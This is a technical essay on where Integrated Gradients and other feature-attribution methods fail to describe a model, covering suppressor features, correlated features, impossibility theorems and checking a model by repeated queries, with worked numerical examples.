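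### A correction for local explanations

A suppressor can also act inside an interaction. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal score is

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

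With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and no noise, IG from a zero baseline gives contributions of 1, 1 and 0. Noise of d = 1 leaves the score at 2 but changes all three contributions, to 2, 0.5 and −0.5.

Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input and converts its weights into a pattern, using nearby training examples. They prove that x₃ gets exactly zero in their example, but the proof uses covariances for the whole population. The method gives more weight to nearby examples, which changes the covariances. At the noisy input above, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so x₃ has half the weight of x₁. If d has variance 1 and the weighting is a Gaussian curve of width 1, the conversion reduces that to about 18%. A narrower curve makes the explanation more local, but it also brings the pattern closer to the original weights, so the method removes less of the suppressor.

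Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS. They tuned every method's settings on validation images from the benchmark, presumably by comparison with the known shapes, which someone with real data wouldn't have.

### Must an important feature be associated with the target?

Critics of IG think these pitfalls affect it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) say that a method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates an association between that feature and the target. IG lacks this property, which they argue people need when they use explanations to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

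The main reply is that an attribution describes the model, and the model does use x₂. If the sensor for x₂ failed and read 0, the prediction at (3, 2) would rise from 1 to 3. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) draws a similar distinction in fairness research. Calling postcode a proxy for race can be a claim about the data, that the two are associated, or a claim about a lending model, that it uses postcode in place of race.

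But "use" is ambiguous here. Changing the recorded value of x₂ changes the output, but changing the noise changes both x₁ and x₂ and leaves the output at z. Haufe and colleagues apply this to hiring. A non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features. For example, if a test underestimates one group's ability by five points, a model needs group membership as an input to correct the scores, and an auditor who had that input deleted would bring the bias back.

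The critics' standard can also mislead a developer who wants to find and remove unused features, a goal that Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. The activation pattern of x₂ is zero, but with the variances used earlier, removing x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.8, even after refitting the model to x₁ alone.

More seriously, the property also rules out features that matter only in combination. In the XOR task, each shape is equally likely to be brighter or darker in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The same is true of x₁ and x₂ in the example from Gjølbye and colleagues, yet PatternLocal rightly assigns importance to both. Clark and colleagues state that their definition of the correct pixels matches the association criterion on XOR, but no pixel would be important under that criterion. A criterion that required an association only once the other features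 are known would include these pixels, but it would also include the suppressor x₂, which is informative about z once x₁ is known. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their definition applies to one feature at a time, and that complex settings need a clearer one.

In the suppressor example, IG's attributions are correct for the function, and the mistake is to read them as facts about the data. An analyst can avoid this by checking separately whether each highly ranked feature is associated with the target. A feature that isn't may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the analyst has to look at it together with other features to find out which.

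### Correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways without losing much accuracy. Suppose both features and the target have variance 1, the correlation between the features is 0.9, and their correlations with the target are 0.8 and 0.7. The table compares least squares with moderately penalised ridge and lasso regressions. At the input (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the IG contributions equal the coefficients.

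| Method | Coefficients | R² | Covariances with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.89, −0.11) | 0.64 | (0.80, 0.70) |
| Ridge | (0.40, 0.23) | 0.58 | (0.60, 0.59) |
| Lasso | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.54) |

The second feature's contribution can be negative, positive or zero, yet the ridge and lasso predictions have a correlation of 0.99. Activation patterns are based on the features' covariances with the prediction, which are much less sensitive to the choice of penalty.

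Tschantz notes that ridge regression tends to use every permitted feature that is correlated with the target. It may therefore give weight to postcode even when the lasso would leave it out. In an audit, an attribution to postcode may then reflect the penalty more than it reflects lending.

When two features of a deep network are exact duplicates, the data can determine their combined attribution but not how IG divides it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, including in the baseline, and two networks agree on every such input. The networks can still respond differently when only one copy changes, so IG can divide the credit differently in each. But the combined attribution must be the same, because it depends only on how the output changes when both copies change together. It is therefore safer to report the combined attribution of strongly correlated features. In the suppressor example,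 this also removes the noise, since 3 and −2 add up to z.

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues found that different architectures with similar accuracy could produce very different explanations, both in which parts of the shapes they highlighted and in which background pixels they wrongly included. This comparison was between architectures, not retrained copies of one network. A more direct test would train the same network from several random starting points and check how well the IG attributions agree across runs, both for single features and for correlated groups. If agreement were much better for the groups, correlation would be the likely cause of the disagreement over single features.

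## What can attributions reveal about how a network will behave?

Suppressors and correlated features can make a linear model's coefficients misleading about the data, but the coefficients still correctly predict how the model's output changes when a feature changes. In a network, IG coefficients can give the wrong size for that change, as they did for the product x₁x₂, and can also give the wrong direction, as an example with one feature shows.

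Let f(t) = t, and let g rise from 0 with slope 2 to 1.5 at t = 0.75, then fall with slope −2. A ReLU network needs only two hidden units to compute g, as 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.75). The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| IG attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Output after raising the feature to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

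With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must equal the whole change in output. The slope of g is 2 over three quarters of the line and −2 over the rest, so its average is 1, the same as for f. Both attributions correctly account for the output's change from 0 to 1. But someone who reads the attribution as a regression coefficient will expect a further increase in the feature to raise the output, and for g it lowers the output. A lender's score could easily have this shape if a little existing debt counted in an applicant's favour and a lot counted against them.

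### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and SHAP, has this problem. Linearity matters here because it implies that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem models the use of attributions as a hypothesis test. An analyst has a yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether raising feature j by a certain amount would raise the output. She sees the attributions for one input and answers by a fixed rule, which may be randomized. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it gives "no" when the correct answer is no. Each is calculated for the model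 in the class that makes it lowest.

Someone who ignores the attributions and guesses "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that, if the class of models is rich enough, no rule based on the attributions has a higher sum than that. The idea of the proof is to build two models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input:

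1. Choose any number c as the attribution of feature j.
2. Construct a function of feature j that rises around the input's value, and bend it further away so that its total change from the baseline is c.
3. Construct another function that falls around the input's value, and bend it so that its total change is also c.
4. Add the same functions of the other features to both. The two models are additive, so all their attributions are identical.
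5. Any rule therefore gives "yes" with the same probability, p, for both models. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

The functions f and g are such a pair, with c = 1. "Rich enough" means that the class contains bent functions like these, a condition ReLU networks easily meet. The baseline must also be far enough away to leave room for the bend.

Since both models are additive, interactions between features have nothing to do with the problem, and a different path from the baseline wouldn't solve it. A different baseline wouldn't either, because the same construction yields another pair of models for that baseline. (The title of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) sounds similar, but its theorem is about ranking features that are correlated with each other.)

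The theorem concerns the attributions for a single input, and comparing several inputs can reveal more. For g, IG gives an attribution of 1 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 1.1, which shows that the output falls. But by completeness, the difference between these attributions equals the difference between the two outputs, which the analyst could have found by running the model twice.

Smooth functions have the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, even for simple polynomials, attributions can have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, with a zero baseline, the attribution for x² − x is negative at every input between 0 and 1, but the output rises with x above ½, so the sign is wrong for half of these inputs.

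The paper names two exceptions. First, if the analyst knows that the model is linear, she can rule out g, and an attribution of 1 then means a coefficient of 1. Second, a plain gradient is the slope at the input, so if it is nonzero, its sign correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall for small enough changes to the input.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the network. At t = 0.7, the gradient of g is 2, but raising t by 0.2 lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.2. For a change of any fixed size, a rich class contains models for which the gradient likewise gives the wrong direction of the effect.

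### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. For an applicant with the score g, a positive attribution for debt would suggest borrowing more, but that would lower the score.

The other use of attributions is to check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray. A zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1, so IG gives x an attribution of zero, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. A feature can also have a nonzero attribution when small changes to it have no effect. With the same baseline, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives x an attribution of 1 at x = 2, where the function is flat.

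A nonzero IG attribution proves that the feature matters somewhere between the baseline and the input, because IG always gives an unused feature zero. The rule "the model uses the feature if its attribution isn't zero" therefore has a specificity of 1, but its worst-case sensitivity is 0. The theorem's measure adds the worst cases of these two quantities, so by that measure the rule is no better than always answering "no". But the rule's "yes" answers are always correct, while always answering "no" never identifies a feature that the model uses. A rule can therefore be "no better than guessing" in the theorem's sense and still be useful when it answers "yes".

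Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on networks trained on eight datasets and plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how much sensitivity a rule gains as its specificity falls. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for IG and SHAP were often close to it. These tests measure typical performance, so they are better evidence about ordinary trained networks than the theorem is. But the paper doesn't report the area under the curves, the usual one-number summary, so it is hard to tell how far each method was from guessing.

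### Attributions as local linear fits

If an IG attribution doesn't describe how the network responds to small changes in the input, it may still describe some other behaviour. Han and colleagues show that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which altered copies of the input they use and in whether the linear model must match the network's outputs or its gradients.

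| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | The input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| IG | The input times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The input times a number just below 1 | Gradients |
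| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | The input with some features set to zero | Outputs |

The result for IG follows because the mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the linear model that best matches the network's gradients along the line is the one whose gradient is the path-averaged gradient. Matching only the outputs along the line would not determine the individual coefficients, and neither does completeness.

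For g, the candidates are straight lines with different slopes. The table gives the squared difference between each candidate's slope and the slope of g.

| Slope of the linear model | Mismatch before t = 0.75 | Mismatch after t = 0.75 | Average from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IG) | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| −2 (gradient at the input) | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

IG has the smallest average mismatch over the whole line, and the gradient has no mismatch near the input. A slope of 0 has the smallest worst-case mismatch, 4, so every linear model is off by at least 4 somewhere on the line.

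Han and colleagues prove the general version, a "no-free-lunch theorem" that every linear fit must be poor in some neighbourhood. This follows because the network's distance from the class of linear models is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve. If the network is linear, that distance is zero and the theorem does not rule out a perfect fit.

When a model is linear, Han and colleagues think an explanation should recover it exactly. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the path-averaged gradient do so by returning the weights w, whereas standard IG returns the contributions. An analyst can recover the weights by dividing the contributions by the feature values, except where a value is zero. Recovering a linear model is a sensible minimum, but it is no evidence about how well a method describes g.

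An experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that how well IG identifies unimportant features depends on how those features are altered. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data (2,938 observations with 20 features). For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, IG was among the best methods at picking ones that hardly affected the prediction, along with LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and gradient times input. When they added Gaussian noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best.

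So IG did contain useful information about how this network responds when inputs return to their baseline values, but not about how it responds to small changes in the input. This also affects how to read comparisons between methods, because a test that replaces pixels with black or grey favours methods that compare the input with black or grey.

### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation provides any substantial information about the model beyond its prediction.

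They assume that the analyst knows which class of functions the model belongs to. The prediction at the input rules out the functions in the class that give a different output there. An explanation then rules out more, and they call it informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before. To measure complexity, they use the Rademacher complexity, which is the average of

the largest value of (1/n) × Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) over all functions h in the set

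where the xᵢ are n random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. A set that can fit any random labels has a high complexity. A set with only one function has a complexity of zero, because a fixed function agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees.

If the analyst knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction together identify the function exactly, so the complexity falls to zero. But if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, the gradient is no longer informative, because it may reflect only a wiggle.

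For other classes, the results for plain gradients are:

| What the analyst knows about the model | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| It is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| It is a polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| It is differentiable and its gradient has a bounded length | No |
| Its gradient has a bounded length and is also Lipschitz | Yes |
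| It is a polynomial with a bounded degree and bounded coefficients | Yes |

The negative results all rely on taking any function that fits the random labels well and changing it only in a tiny region around the input, so that its gradient there matches the explanation. If the region is small enough, the random points almost surely lie outside it, so the new function fits the labels just as well. A bound on how fast the gradient can change makes such a change impossible.

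Günther and colleagues prove these results for plain gradients and caution that IG might behave differently because it covers a larger region. But the same construction works for IG when the functions are differentiable and there are two or more features. It keeps the function h, which fits the labels, outside a thin tube around the line from the baseline to the input, and blends h into the true model f inside the tube. The blended function has exactly the same IG attributions as f. Random points almost never fall on the line, so a thin enough tube contains none of them, and the blended function fits the labels as well as h does.

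Shapley values depend on even more of the input space, but they can be uninformative too. Günther and colleagues prove this for decision trees of unlimited depth and for additive models built from such trees. The second result holds even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model. That contribution describes the feature's function at only one value, and a deep tree's output can vary almost arbitrarily at other values. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative if n is large enough.

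"Informative" is a weak standard here. An explanation meets it if the complexity falls at all, and the definition doesn't identify what the analyst has learned. Günther and colleagues call this standard necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, so failing it is more significant than passing it. They find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act without further assurances about the model.

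### What smoothness does for IG

A bound on how fast the gradient changes also limits how wrong an IG coefficient can be about small changes. Suppose that the gradient is L-Lipschitz, as in the earlier stability bound. At position t on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, the gradient differs from the gradient at the input by at most L(1 − t)‖x − x′‖. The average of 1 − t is ½, so

‖∇f(x) − w(x)‖ ≤ (L/2)‖x − x′‖

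If a feature's coefficient is larger in absolute value than the bound's right-hand side, it must have the same sign as the slope at the input. For x² − x with a zero baseline, L is 2, so the right-hand side is x, and the coefficient is x − 1. The bound guarantees the correct sign when x is below ½, and the sign is correct only in that range.

For images, the guarantee is rarely useful. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with typical values of 0.5 is about 194 away from a black baseline, so a coefficient has to exceed 97L for the guarantee to apply. A coefficient of 0.01 would require L to be about 0.0001 or less. Moving the baseline closer to the input tightens the bound, but the attributions then account for a smaller change in the output.

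Other kinds of knowledge about the model help more:

| What the analyst knows | What IG at one input then reveals |
|---|---|
| The model is linear | The coefficient of every feature that differs from its baseline value |
| Raising the feature never lowers the output, or never raises it, but she doesn't know which | Which of the two is true, if the attribution isn't zero |
| The model is a ReLU network without biases, and the baseline is zero | The gradient at the input, for every feature that isn't zero |
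| Only that completeness holds and that IG gives unused features zero | The total change in output, and some of the features that contributed to it |

Logistic regression belongs in the second row because each of its weights has a fixed sign. The third row follows from Hesse and colleagues' result that the gradient of the bias-free networks in that row is constant between zero and the input. These networks can't compute g, which needs the constant 0.75 inside its second unit.

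### Are trained networks as bad as the theorems allow?

The impossibility theorem is about the worst model in a class. Training may rarely produce models like g, since networks usually aren't trained to deceive the analyst. If 90% of the networks with a certain attribution behaved like f, the rule "a positive attribution means that the output rises" would be right for 90% of them, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem.

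This reply is correct about the theorem, but it needs evidence about trained networks, and that evidence is mixed. IG did identify features that the life-expectancy network could do without. But Inception's score levelled off long before most photographs reached normal brightness, so IG routinely gives large attributions to features that have almost no local effect on that network's score. The ROC curves from the eight datasets also suggest that the failures aren't confined to specially constructed models.

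Training can make networks more regular. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so restricting the class to low-curvature models doesn't have to exclude good ones. They also point out that nobody knows how low the curvature has to be. Gradients are fully informative at zero curvature, where the class contains only linear models, and uninformative when curvature is unlimited. For values in between, their theorem guarantees that gradients carry some information but doesn't establish how much.

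Another way to restore the information is to add to the explanation instead of restricting the model. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a certain radius of the input. The developer would have to establish that guarantee only for that region, not for the whole network. The proof still assumes that the gradient's length is bounded everywhere.

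Günther and colleagues defend judging a local explanation by what it reveals about other inputs, against the objection that it is only meant to account for one decision. The objection is partly right for IG, since its attributions do divide up a real difference in output. But they reply that methods such as IG compute their explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, and they doubt that anyone could formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation. Questions about recourse also concern other inputs.

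### Testing by repeated queries

Someone with a precise question about a network's behaviour can instead change the input and run the model again. Running g once more at t = 1.1 shows that the output falls to 0.8, which no attribution at t = 1 could establish. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, once the task is well defined, repeated evaluations like this can outperform more complex attribution methods.

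One run is enough for one specific change. If the question is about a range of changes, the analyst can draw changes at random from that range and count how many raise the output. By a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed to estimate this proportion with 95% confidence is at most

ln(40) / (2 × margin²)

This gives 738 runs for a margin of five percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of one point. An example in the paper by Bilodeau and colleagues needs roughly 20,000 evaluations. A precise test can therefore require far more computation than IG, but a rough one is practical for most networks.

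The formula doesn't depend on the architecture, the curvature or the number of features. This is a big advantage over the guarantees for attributions, which all require some knowledge of the model.

A claim about every possible change is much harder to check than a claim about a proportion. Trying every combination of ten values for each of ten features takes ten billion runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of features. The network could still behave differently between the tested points, so ruling out every exception again requires a bound on how fast the output can change.

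The analyst also has to choose which changes to test, and some may be unrealistic. For example, raising an applicant's income without changing anything else on the form may produce an application unlike any real one. The points along IG's line from the baseline to the input can be unrealistic in the same way.

Testing every pixel value of a photograph separately is slow, whereas IG scores all of them at once, so it may make sense to use IG to select features and then test those by changing their values. The tests would catch an attribution with the wrong sign but would miss a feature that IG had wrongly scored as zero, so the analyst should also test some low-scoring features.
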